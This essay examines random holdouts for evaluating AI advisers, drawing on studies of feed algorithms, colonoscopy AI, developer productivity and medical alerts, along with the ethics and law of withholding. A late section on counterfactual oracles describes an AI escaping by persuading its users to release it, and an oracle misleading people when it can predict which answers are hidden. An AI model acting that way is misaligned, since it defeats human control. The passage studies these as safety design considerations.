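Some of the best evidence on carry-over comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, users could choose a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. They could also choose an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. About three quarters had been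 using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

The table shows the change in percentage points, compared with users who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritizes issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
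| Finds the investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every change in the middle column is statistically significant, and none in the last column is. (Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.) A small sample can't explain the lack of effect from switching off, because that comparison had 3,759 users and the other had only 1,206.

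The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people started following those activists. They would still see the activists' posts on a chronological feed, so switching them back would not have restored the feed they had before. Gauthier and colleagues checked this by collecting the posts that participants saw, or would have seen, on their chronological feeds at the end of the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who had switched to the algorithm had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not.

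Suppose X had switched off its algorithm for a random 5% of its users to find out what its users would think without it. X would probably have found the same opinions in both groups and concluded that the algorithm had no effect on politics.

Meta had already run an experiment much like this. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). The journalist Ingram puts the sample at more than 20,000 people on Facebook and about as many on Instagram. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly.

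This null result is evidence about the effect of switching an algorithm off, but it can't show whether the algorithm had already changed people's attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people continued to follow may explain the null result. They point out that a 2018 experiment did reduce political polarization by having people leave Facebook entirely, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed there.

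The X experiment randomly assigned who switched feeds, but people had chosen their original feed themselves. The comparison within each column of the table is therefore fair, although the two columns describe different kinds of people. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on such traits and still found an effect only from switching the algorithm on. They acknowledge that the groups may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much people want to control what they see, and so might react differently to the same posts.

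A cleaner test would start with people who had never used the algorithm, switch it on for a random half, and later switch it off for a random half of that group. Until someone runs that test, carry-over is a likely but unproven explanation for the difference between the columns.

### Working without AI between AI cases

Let p₀ be the outcome for people who have never used the AI, p₁ the outcome with the AI, and k the share of its effect that remains in withheld cases. The withheld arm then shows p₀ + k(p₁ − p₀), so the measured effect is

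(1 − k)(p₁ − p₀)

For political attitudes on X, k may be close to 1. The measured effect would then be close to zero, no matter how many users are in the withheld arm.

In other settings, k can be negative. If people lose a skill because the AI usually does the work, they will do worse in withheld cases than if they had never used the AI, and it will look more useful than it is.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. It measured how often 19 experienced doctors working without the AI found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

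Suppose that doctors at such a center find adenomas in 30% of patients when they use the AI. A comparison with withheld cases would show the AI adding nearly eight percentage points, but a comparison with the doctors' own earlier record would show it adding less than two.

The drop may have other causes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the study compared two periods without randomization, so the season or the mix of patients could have changed. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, observes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, and that busier doctors may have missed more. The researchers told The Hospitalist that a drop at several centers and among most of the doctors points to a real change in behavior, but a heavier workload could also have affected most of them.

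A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. Each of its 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations in total. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
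| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors seemed to improve after the AI was removed, but this mostly reflects which of them did the examinations. Three doctors with low detection rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in that phase, and the gain almost disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after using AI than before, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds fell by an estimated 31%, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. A modest loss of skill is therefore consistent with both studies, though they counted different kinds of growths.

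Pedersen and colleagues also point to a difference in timing. The Polish doctors were using AI for some patients and not for others during the same months, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using the AI. That would be a problem for random withholding, because a doctor whose alerts are withheld in one case out of twenty is still using the AI for other patients, as the Polish doctors were. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

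The same problem could affect studies of programmers. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) warn that developers who use AI for a long time may get worse at working without it. A later comparison of their work with and without AI could then show a large speedup even if they work no faster with AI than they once did alone.

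### Waiting for the influence to fade

A wash-out period is a gap between a person's last use of the AI and the start of measurement. It suits effects that fade. If a doctor's dependence on alerts halves every four weeks, an eighth of it remains after 12 weeks, and the evaluator can start counting cases then.

Nobody knows in advance how long the gap should be, but if outcomes in the withheld arm are still changing from month to month, the wash-out is probably not complete. Levelling off doesn't show that it is complete, because outcomes can stabilize without returning to where they started. An X user who followed twenty activists because of the algorithm may still be following them a year later, and a longer gap won't change that.

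Wash-out also requires the evaluator to withhold output from the same people for months instead of from scattered cases. One person's cases resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of scattered cases. If the AI is helpful, withholding it for months also exposes those people to more harm.

Some people have no earlier skill to return to. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, in which someone fails to develop an ability because the AI does the work that would have taught it. A radiologist who has used AI since the first week of training won't learn to read scans alone if the AI is withheld for three months. To find out how such doctors would have performed without AI, a hospital would have to train some of them without it from the beginning.

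Whether any of this is an error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A hospital planning for a computer failure needs to know how its current doctors would manage tomorrow without the AI, and withheld cases with no wash-out period measure this correctly. They are misleading only as evidence of what would have happened if the hospital had never adopted the AI.

### Twitter's never-exposed users

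The surest protection against carry-over is a group that never uses the AI. When Twitter began ranking its main feed with machine learning in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of its users worldwide, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% sample of the other users.

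The researchers measured amplification, which is how much further a party's tweets reached among users with the ranked feed than among users without it. At 0%, both groups were equally likely to see one of the party's tweets, and at 100%, users with the ranked feed were twice as likely. Between April and August 2020, amplification in Canada was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In the United Kingdom, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party had the larger figure in six of the seven countries studied, and in Germany the difference was not significant.

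A holdout like this avoids two of the problems in the X experiment. Users in the withheld arm had no follows left over from the ranked feed, because they had never used it. They also hadn't chosen the chronological feed, so they resembled other users at the start.

But Twitter's ranking still affected what users with the old chronological feed saw. Only 1% of users were in this group, so a member who followed 200 accounts would on average follow just two others with the old feed. The remaining 198 could retweet posts that the ranking had shown them, and those posts then appeared in the chronological feed.

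For example, suppose a tweet would reach 4% of users if nobody had a ranked feed. It instead reaches 10% of the users with ranked feeds, and their retweets carry it to 6% of the withheld arm. The measured amplification is 10/6 − 1, or 67%, but the amplification relative to a Twitter without ranking is 10/4 − 1, or 150%.

Huszár and colleagues expect spillover of this kind to make the two groups look more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. This strengthens the finding that ranking amplified political tweets, but it gives less support to the measured gap between parties. If one party's supporters retweet more of what the ranking shows them, that party's tweets will reach the withheld group more often, and its amplification will be understated more than its rival's.

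The ranking also changed over the years, partly because Twitter used the differences between the two groups to improve it. The 2020 figures therefore describe that year's ranking, not everything users had seen since 2016.

A company also has to set up a never-exposed group before launch. X can't create one today from people who have used its algorithm for years. It could still withhold the algorithm from a random share of new users, but they would join a network whose other members had long used it.

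### Withholding from whole sites

Spillover can also make an AI look better than it is. Suppose that 100 patients in a hospital each need a visit from a specialist team that has time for only 50. Without alerts, the team chooses more or less at random, so each patient has a 50% chance of a visit. The hospital then introduces an alert but withholds it for two patients, and the team visits patients with alerts first. Fifty of the 98 patients with alerts get a visit, or 51%, and the two without alerts get none. The team makes as many visits as before, and patients with alerts are only one percentage point more likely to get a visit than they would be in a hospital without alerts. But comparing them with the two patients without alerts gives a difference of 51 points.

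To correct this, the hospital needs a comparison with hospitals where nobody gets alerts. Withholding more alerts at random can't fix it, because patients whose alerts were withheld would still be competing with the others for the same team. Randomizing whole sites provides the comparison, and it also stops doctors from sharing what they have learned from the AI with colleagues in the withheld arm. In the Nairobi trials, which randomized clinicians, someone with the tool could still have advised a coworker without it.

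Randomizing whole hospitals greatly reduces precision. Take 20 hospitals with 5,000 patients each, and suppose that only 1% of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between hospitals. The formula for clustered cases in the previous section multiplies the required number of cases by 1 + 4,999 × 0.01, or about 51. The 100,000 patients then provide about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. Randomizing by hospital also rules out a small holdout, because the smallest possible one is a single hospital, or 5% of the total. If that hospital does worse, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing AI or something else about the hospital.

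Hospitals at least have walls. Users of a social network follow people everywhere, so any line drawn between groups of users will cut through many connections. A company could withhold its ranking from whole countries, which would stop much of the spillover, but there are few countries to randomize and their politics differ for many other reasons. (Question-answering AIs can have a similar problem, because one AI's published answer may affect the outcome on which another AI's hidden answer is scored.)

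Randomizing sites does not prevent carry-over. If all 20 hospitals have used the alerts for years and ten switch the alerts off, the doctors in those ten still have the habits they formed. Avoiding both problems requires withholding the AI from whole sites starting on the day the others get it.

### Developers who won't work without AI

Stripe randomly let some suspicious payments through without needing its customers' agreement. But in many studies, people know they may lose the AI, and some decline to take part. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programming.

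In METR's first study, Becker and colleagues paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source software they knew well. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. Over 246 tasks in early 2025, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

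Becker and colleagues considered whether heavy users of AI might have avoided the study because they didn't want to work without it on half of their tasks. Nobody mentioned this during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that he probably wouldn't take part again for that reason.

By the next study, which began in August 2025, many more developers felt this way. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing share declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

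| Study | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the new figures probably understate the speedup, because the developers and tasks missing from the study are the ones people expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would shorten six of them by 10% and the other four by 60%, and the developer submits only the six. The study will find a saving of 10%, although the average over all ten is 30%. The random draw works perfectly here, and adding a thousand developers who behaved the same way wouldn't change the result.

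Developers can be wrong about where AI helps, as the first study showed, so AI might not have saved so much time on the missing tasks. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people who would have worked without AI for higher pay. Both new intervals include zero, and METR calls the data very weak evidence about the size of the change. The data cover the tools of late 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

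Some developers abandoned tasks after the draw, which can bias the comparison even for the people in the study. In the first study, the dropout was balanced, as developers left seven tasks unfinished where AI was forbidden and six where it was allowed. In the later one, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the hardest tasks only when they have no AI, the remaining tasks without AI are easier than those with it.

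Participants can also use AI when it is forbidden. Becker and colleagues reviewed 54 recordings of developers working under such a rule and found three cases in which they had broken it. Their study also allowed ordinary search engines, some of which use AI. When a hospital withholds its alert, the doctor may ask a chatbot about the patient. The withheld cases then exclude only the hospital's AI, so other AI may still have influenced the outcomes.

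### Asking for consent before the draw

An evaluator who needs people's agreement should ask for it before the random draw, so that the two arms are alike at the start. If a company first assigned people to lose the AI and then asked only them for permission, its heaviest users would refuse. The company would then be comparing lighter users without the AI to a mix of light and heavy users with it.

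Random assignment doesn't keep the groups alike if people drop out of them at different rates. Participants in the X experiment agreed to take part before they learned which feed they would get, but 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of the others. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far this could have distorted their results and concluded that it didn't explain them. A gap of about two percentage points is fairly harmless, though one of 20 points would not be.

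Asking people before the random draw also leaves out those who refuse. METR already waited until developers had joined and submitted their tasks before drawing at random, and its main problem arose before that point. An evaluator can at least count the refusals and ask people how much they use the AI, to see how the volunteers differ from the rest. An evaluator could avoid refusals by not asking anyone, but that raises a question of fairness.

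METR is considering several changes to its design:

- Shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, should persuade more people to follow the rules. They would reveal less about effects that take months to appear.
- If METR chooses the tasks, developers can't hold any back. But the results then depend on how well those tasks represent real work, which is why the first study let developers bring their own.
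- Each developer could use AI for every task or for none. This removes much of the reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects even more people to decline, and the study would need more developers to reach the same precision.

METR also plans to rely more on records of how people use AI and on questionnaires, neither of which requires withholding AI from anyone. In METR's May survey (2026) of 349 technical workers, the median estimate of the speedup from AI was threefold. METR doubts that such answers are accurate, partly because its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

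The same survey gives a rough idea of how much it would cost to overcome refusal with money. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence because the question was hypothetical. It suggests that a future survey actually take away some respondents' access for a month with a certain probability, so that people have a reason to think carefully about their answer.

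If the 29% is about right, someone who earns $10,000 a month would want $2,900 to go without AI for a month, and withholding it from 50 such people would cost $145,000. But half of the respondents named a higher figure, and an offer of 29% would lose many of the people who depend on AI most. The evaluator would have to pay considerably more to include them. METR expects such experiments to become more expensive as working without AI takes more extra effort.

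## Whether withholding is fair to the people who go without

A developer who doesn't want to work without AI can turn down METR's study, but a patient usually has no such choice, because nobody tells her that the hospital has hidden an alert from her doctor.

The complaint is hardest to answer when people already know that the tool works. In the Taiwanese trial, heart-risk alerts cut deaths within 90 days by 0.7 percentage points. If a hospital accepted that result, switched the alerts on, and then withheld them from 1,000 similar patients to keep measuring the model, it should expect about seven extra deaths. Nobody could tell which patients the alerts would have saved, but the hospital would know the approximate number when it randomly selected the patients. What it learned would benefit other patients.

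*Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists objections that Stéphane Baele raised in 2013 against randomized trials in development economics, and several apply here. A random draw treats people with equal claims unequally. If they haven't consented, it also overrides their right to decide and uses them as a means to help others. Chislett and colleagues also worry about honesty, because a patient who doesn't know about the holdout may reasonably expect her doctor to have her risk score.

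They also argue, in partial defense, that withholding a score takes no treatment away. That defense works only if the doctor thinks of the treatment without the score, and alerts are useful because doctors sometimes don't.

### When nobody knows whether the advice helps

Medical researchers usually justify random assignment by clinical equipoise, which means that the medical community is uncertain which treatment is best, even if individual doctors have hunches. If experts don't know whether patients do better with an alert or without it, neither group gets care known to be worse.

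People's confidence in a tool is a poor guide to whether it helps. Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, seem almost certain to help because they are cheap and warn doctors early about a dangerous condition. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports that mortality at a South American teaching hospital was lower after it introduced an alert and a set of recommended steps than before.

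Randomized trials have been much less encouraging. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, describes the first one, which Wilson and colleagues ran at the University of Pennsylvania. They assigned 1,201 patients to alerts and 1,192 to usual care, and found no difference between the groups in kidney function, dialysis and death after seven days.

In 2021, Wilson and colleagues published a larger trial with about 6,000 patients at six US hospitals. The kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of cases with alerts and 20.9% of cases without. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. That comparison included only 765 patients and nobody has a good explanation for the difference, so chance may account for some of it. Even so, patients there who went without alerts had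 no obvious reason to think they were treated unfairly.

*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert for acute kidney injury, with recommended steps, on 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed and treated the injury more often, but patients did no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found that the injury worsened less with alerts, but no fewer patients died.

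AI tutors are a newer example. In Sierra Leone, Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) randomly chose half of the mathematics classrooms in each school and grade to use Gemini for eight weeks. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) randomized whole grades in Tennessee for two years. Some grades used Khan Academy's practice site and AI tutor in remedial sessions, while the others had their usual sessions. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) randomized instructors at the University of Maryland. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) let instructors design their own AI tools and randomly chose which classes got them first.

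| Trial | Students | Effect on learning, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, classrooms | 1,763 | +0.26 |
| Tennessee, grades in 18 schools | Below grade level in mathematics | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Maryland, 30 instructors | 2,379 | −0.37 in sections of the same course |
| 19 universities, classes | 7,200 | +0.26 to +0.32 |

(A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.)

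The Tennessee gains were about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Students messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university in Maryland had planned to give its assistant to all 40,000 students, but the provost asked for a study first. The grades suggest that the students of the 15 instructors without the assistant were better off, though anyone who believed in the tool would have said that these instructors and students were losing out. The estimated losses from having the assistant were more than twice as large for first-generation students, whom people might particularly have wanted to help, as for other students.

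Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, doubts the estimated loss of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses because only about 15% of students with access ever used the assistant. If only the users lost anything, they must have lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%, which is hard to believe. The trial may therefore have left the university nearly as uncertain as before, which supports the case for equipoise.

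Some students may also lose more than others by going without the tutor, which an average effect doesn't show. In Sierra Leone, the estimated effect was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation of starting skill. If that trend is a straight line, a student who began one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06 standard deviations, and one who began the same distance above average gained about 0.45.

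Uncertainty justifies a first trial much better than a permanent holdout. Chislett and colleagues argue that if a score has been proved to help patients, there is no uncertainty to justify withholding it, and if it doesn't help, there is no reason to use it. This seems slightly too simple, because proof from one hospital may not hold in another, and a score may stop working after treatments change. But a hospital that claims uncertainty should be able to say what has changed since the last good trial, not merely that it would like more data.

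### Errors that reach everyone else

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend holdouts without relying on equipoise. They admit that a holdout looks ethically doubtful, but argue that it is often better than the alternatives, which eventually give every patient a faulty score. A holdout confines the harm from inaccurate predictions to the people in it, so they see at least considering one as an ethical imperative.

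In their pre-eclampsia example, the score has to deteriorate only slightly for this argument to work. A perfect score would prevent about 1,300 cases over five years, and the best holdout gives up 71 of them, or about 5% of the benefit. If an old score would lose more than that over the same period, the holdout results in fewer cases overall.

A lower total doesn't answer the complaint that some women are harmed to achieve it. A better question is what each woman would prefer before the draw, when she has a 2.6% chance of being in the holdout. Spread over all 400,000 pregnancies, the 71 cases add about 1 in 5,600 to her risk. Keeping the old score would add about 1 in 1,500 if it lost a fifth of its benefit, so a woman who didn't know which group she would be in should choose to have a holdout.

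A pregnant patient would not choose random withholding to benefit from her own data, because the hospital can refit the score only after her pregnancy ends. Her data help later patients, just as data from women whose scores were withheld in earlier years have improved the score she will probably receive.

A hospital that withholds advice from 2% of patients gives up about 2% of the advice's benefit. The total benefit still rises if accurate refitting helps everyone else by more than that, whether the advice helps a little or a lot. But the more the advice helps, the greater the expected harm to each person who goes without it, from about one extra case of pre-eclampsia per 300 women to about one extra death per 140 patients in the Taiwanese trial. At some point people will reasonably say that no gain to others justifies that harm.

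Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume in their proof that the harm of leaving a patient without a score is finite. They concede that where doing so even once is unacceptable, the hospital must accept a worse score. They think holdouts are easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care usually works well.

Chislett and colleagues use two models to show when withholding a risk score is acceptable and when it is not. SPARRA estimates each Scottish patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year and is updated monthly. A family doctor who lacks the score has much other information about the patient, and usually has time to notice a problem later. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and prompt treatment may save their lives. Chislett and colleagues say that withholding its alerts would be a gross violation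 of research ethics, with or without consent.

The severity of an illness strengthens the case both for and against withholding, because when having no score is more dangerous, having a bad one usually is too. Whether anyone can still correct a mistake is a better guide than severity. A missed sepsis alert may do irreversible harm, but the effects of a missing SPARRA score can usually be reversed.

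The argument also weakens when the same people always go without. If a region withholds a score from one hospital for ten years, that hospital's patients bear the burden on every visit, and Chislett and colleagues warn of a postcode lottery. The argument fails if the hospital has a good alternative to withholding. Records of exactly how doctors responded to each score might let analysts subtract the score's influence, although Chislett and colleagues say that no part of the UK's health system yet collects such data.

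### Whether people object to harm or to experiments

Some opposition to holdouts may have little to do with harm. *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections* (2019) summarizes 16 studies that Meyer and colleagues ran with 5,873 people. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, and of giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of a random experiment to find out which was better. In one scenario, a hospital director uses posters, badges, or a trial comparing the two to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections.

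Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, think this comparison is misleading. For example, if 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%. A random choice between the two is unacceptable to 60%, even though nobody in the example dislikes experiments.

In the original studies, each person rated only one option. Dietvorst and colleagues therefore used new answers from 99 people to estimate how the same person would have rated both policies. In the seven scenarios they reanalyzed, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiment and 3.44 for the policy each person liked less, so the aversion disappeared.

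They had different objections to the other two scenarios. The director who runs the trial knows about both posters and badges but denies each doctor one of them, perhaps to save a trivial sum. The director who only puts up posters may never have thought of badges. People might fairly judge the first director more harshly.

*Is randomization repugnant?* (2020), by Heck, Chabris, Meyer and colleagues, responded with five preregistered studies in which the same people rated both the policies and the experiments. People often disapproved of an experiment even when they approved of both policies. Having the same people rate both answers the statistical criticism, but Dietvorst and colleagues had already pointed out that it wouldn't remove the extra information in the scenarios. The dispute continued in 2023, when Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis published *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*.

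For holdouts, it matters more whether people accept both policies. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that an organization can make an experiment acceptable by leaving out objectionable policies. Before a hospital launches an alert, patients who go without it receive ordinary care. Once the alert has been saving lives for five years, most people would object if the hospital switched it off for everyone, and they could object to switching it off for 2% of patients without having any special dislike of experiments.

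Launching a tool without a comparison group also exposes people to risk. *Terracotta*, a paper about software for classroom research, points out that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class is running an uncontrolled experiment, with the same risk of inferior teaching as a controlled one. Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, argues that health systems often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because they control whether anyone can learn what their policies do. The kidney alerts illustrate the need for such experiments.

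### Consent and the law

People also dislike being enrolled in experiments without being asked, and *Terracotta* describes strong public objections when this happened to users of educational technology. Such experiments are routine on social media, where *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that users rarely know about the tests, which usually carry minimal risk because they compare things like the wording of a message.

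The website Rethinking Clinical Trials suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking them to help find out. A doctor can honestly say this only when there is equipoise. If a score has already been shown to help, an honest doctor would have to ask patients to give up something that probably helps them so that the score stays accurate for other people, and fewer patients will agree.

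If advice is withheld only from volunteers, their event rate can differ greatly from the rate for all patients. Suppose 30% of patients volunteer, and without advice their event rate is 3%, compared with 5.9% for the others. A holdout of volunteers would have a rate of 3%, although the rate for all patients without advice is about 5%. The hospital can still measure the benefit of advice to volunteers fairly if it randomizes only among them.

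Telling all patients about the holdout and letting them opt out does less damage to the estimate. If 5% opt out and their risk is twice that of the other patients, an estimate that ignores them is too low by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Consent also does not fully excuse withholding. Chislett and colleagues say that a hospital must still minimize the risk to volunteers, and that someone in hospital with possible sepsis is in no state to consent freely. They worry that doctors will pressure patients to volunteer, and that patients from underrepresented groups may feel they have to join so that the new score works for people like them.

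UK law doesn't necessarily require patients' consent to train a model on their records, though they can opt out of research uses, and doctors don't need consent to consult a model's score. Chislett and colleagues think withholding a score may still require informed consent on ethical grounds. But they also say that a model meant for the whole population needs a holdout group chosen without consent, and they leave hospitals to weigh these concerns case by case.

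Under US federal research rules, an ethics board can waive consent if, among other conditions, a study involves no more than minimal risk and couldn't practicably go ahead without the waiver. The rules define research as an investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so they often don't cover a hospital's internal quality-improvement project.

A first trial of a score, when equipoise (real uncertainty about whether the score helps) is most likely, is clearly research and gets an ethics review. A permanent holdout that only keeps a proven score up to date looks like maintenance, so it may escape review even though its patients are the ones most clearly giving up a benefit.

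Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses the feedback problem in high-risk systems that keep learning after launch. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. It doesn't require a holdout, and its wording doesn't obviously cover a score that stays fixed until a hospital replaces it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to those in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

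### Lowering the cost to the people who go without

An organization can often delay the AI for some people instead of denying it to them. In the trial by Li and colleagues at 19 universities, classes in the control group got their AI tools one teaching term later. Delaying access is particularly easy to defend when the organization lacks the staff to launch everywhere at once, because somebody has to wait and a lottery is a fair way to decide who.

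If people only have to wait for the tool, the comparison soon ends. Li and colleagues measured the effect over a term, but they observed few classes using the tools a second or third time, so they can't say much about whether the gains last. Once everyone has the tool, there are also no new outcomes without its advice to use in refitting it later. And if sites start at different random times until all of them have the tool, as in a Welsh trial of an emergency-admission score, analysts have to separate the tool's effect from whatever else changed over the same months.

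Another option is to withhold advice only where the stakes are lowest. In the example of 100,000 hospital patients, 10,000 are at high risk. Withholding advice from 2% of all patients leads to 20 extra events a year, about 13 of them among high-risk patients. If the hospitals always show the advice for high-risk patients, only about seven extra events remain. But then they can't tell how high-risk patients would do without it, so the event rate for all patients without advice could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%.

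Withholding from 0.5% of the high-risk patients is a compromise. It affects 50 people and leads to about three extra events. It gives an estimate for that group, though with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

A hospital can also limit withholding to cases where the model's output is least certain, such as those just above the alert cutoff. In these cases, the doctor's own judgment is most likely to be as good as the model's recommendation. But the results will come only from borderline patients, and if those patients benefit least from alerts, the results will understate the benefit to other patients.

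Stopping the holdout early once a benefit is detected protects people less than it seems to. With a 2% holdout, the hospitals have only about an even chance of detecting the benefit after a full year, and by then the 20 extra events have happened. When a holdout does stop early, the estimated benefit also tends to be too large.

Rotation shares the burden more evenly. The hospitals could divide regular patients into 50 groups and withhold advice from one group each month, so that everybody goes without for one month in 50. The number of extra events stays about the same. But each group has just been using the AI, so carry-over is at its worst, and the hospitals learn only the effect of a short break. Never giving some people the AI produces the cleanest estimate, but it is also the least fair arrangement.

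Finally, the hospitals could let a clinician who is worried about a patient see the hidden score. Suppose they withhold advice from 1,000 patients, and doctors ask for it in the 100 cases that worry them most. Without advice, 20 of those 100 patients and about 30 of the other 900 would have an event. If advice prevents a fifth of events, withholding it from all 1,000 would cause ten extra events, and the override would prevent four of them.

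| How the hospitals count | Events in withheld arm | Events with advice | Apparent benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides allowed | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.0 |
| Overrides allowed, everyone stays in the arm drawn | 4.6% | 4.0% | 0.6 |
| Overrides allowed, those patients dropped | 3.3% | 4.0% | −0.7 |

Dropping the overridden cases makes helpful advice look harmful, because it removes the sickest patients from only one arm. The hospitals should keep all patients in the arm they were assigned to and record each request. They can then divide the 0.6-point difference by 0.9, the share of patients whose doctors didn't ask for the advice, which gives 0.67 points, the true benefit for that group. They still won't know how the 100 patients whose doctors were most worried would have done without the advice.

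## Whether the design would work for very capable advisers

Unlike a hospital's risk score, a very capable adviser might understand the whole withholding arrangement, including how often its answers stay hidden and what its users do when they don't get one.

That understanding might not help the oracle. A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for answers that people read, and it can't persuade anyone with answers that are erased before anyone reads them. If it aims only for reward, greater ability just makes its forecasts better. The safeguard relies on a random draw rather than on people spotting misleading answers, which probably gets harder as the oracle improves.

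*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would get its users to release it, and escaping brings it the highest possible reward. Under ordinary scoring, the oracle gives that answer. In the counterfactual design, the system gives the oracle zero reward and shuts it down before anyone reads a published answer, so it gains nothing by escaping.

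The oracle must be unable to predict, even partly, which answers will be withheld. Suppose a ministry hides 1% of an oracle's answers, but only on Mondays, when it has staff to record the outcomes. An oracle that detects this pattern loses no reward by misleading people on other days. The guarantee also covers only the oracle's incentives, not the effects of its answers, so an honest forecast can still start a bank run if enough depositors read it.

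### Decisions that are rare or happen once

Random withholding works best when an adviser makes many similar decisions. The table shows what happens at a withholding rate of 1%.

| Decisions a year | Average hidden answers a year | Chance of a year with none | Time to collect 100 |
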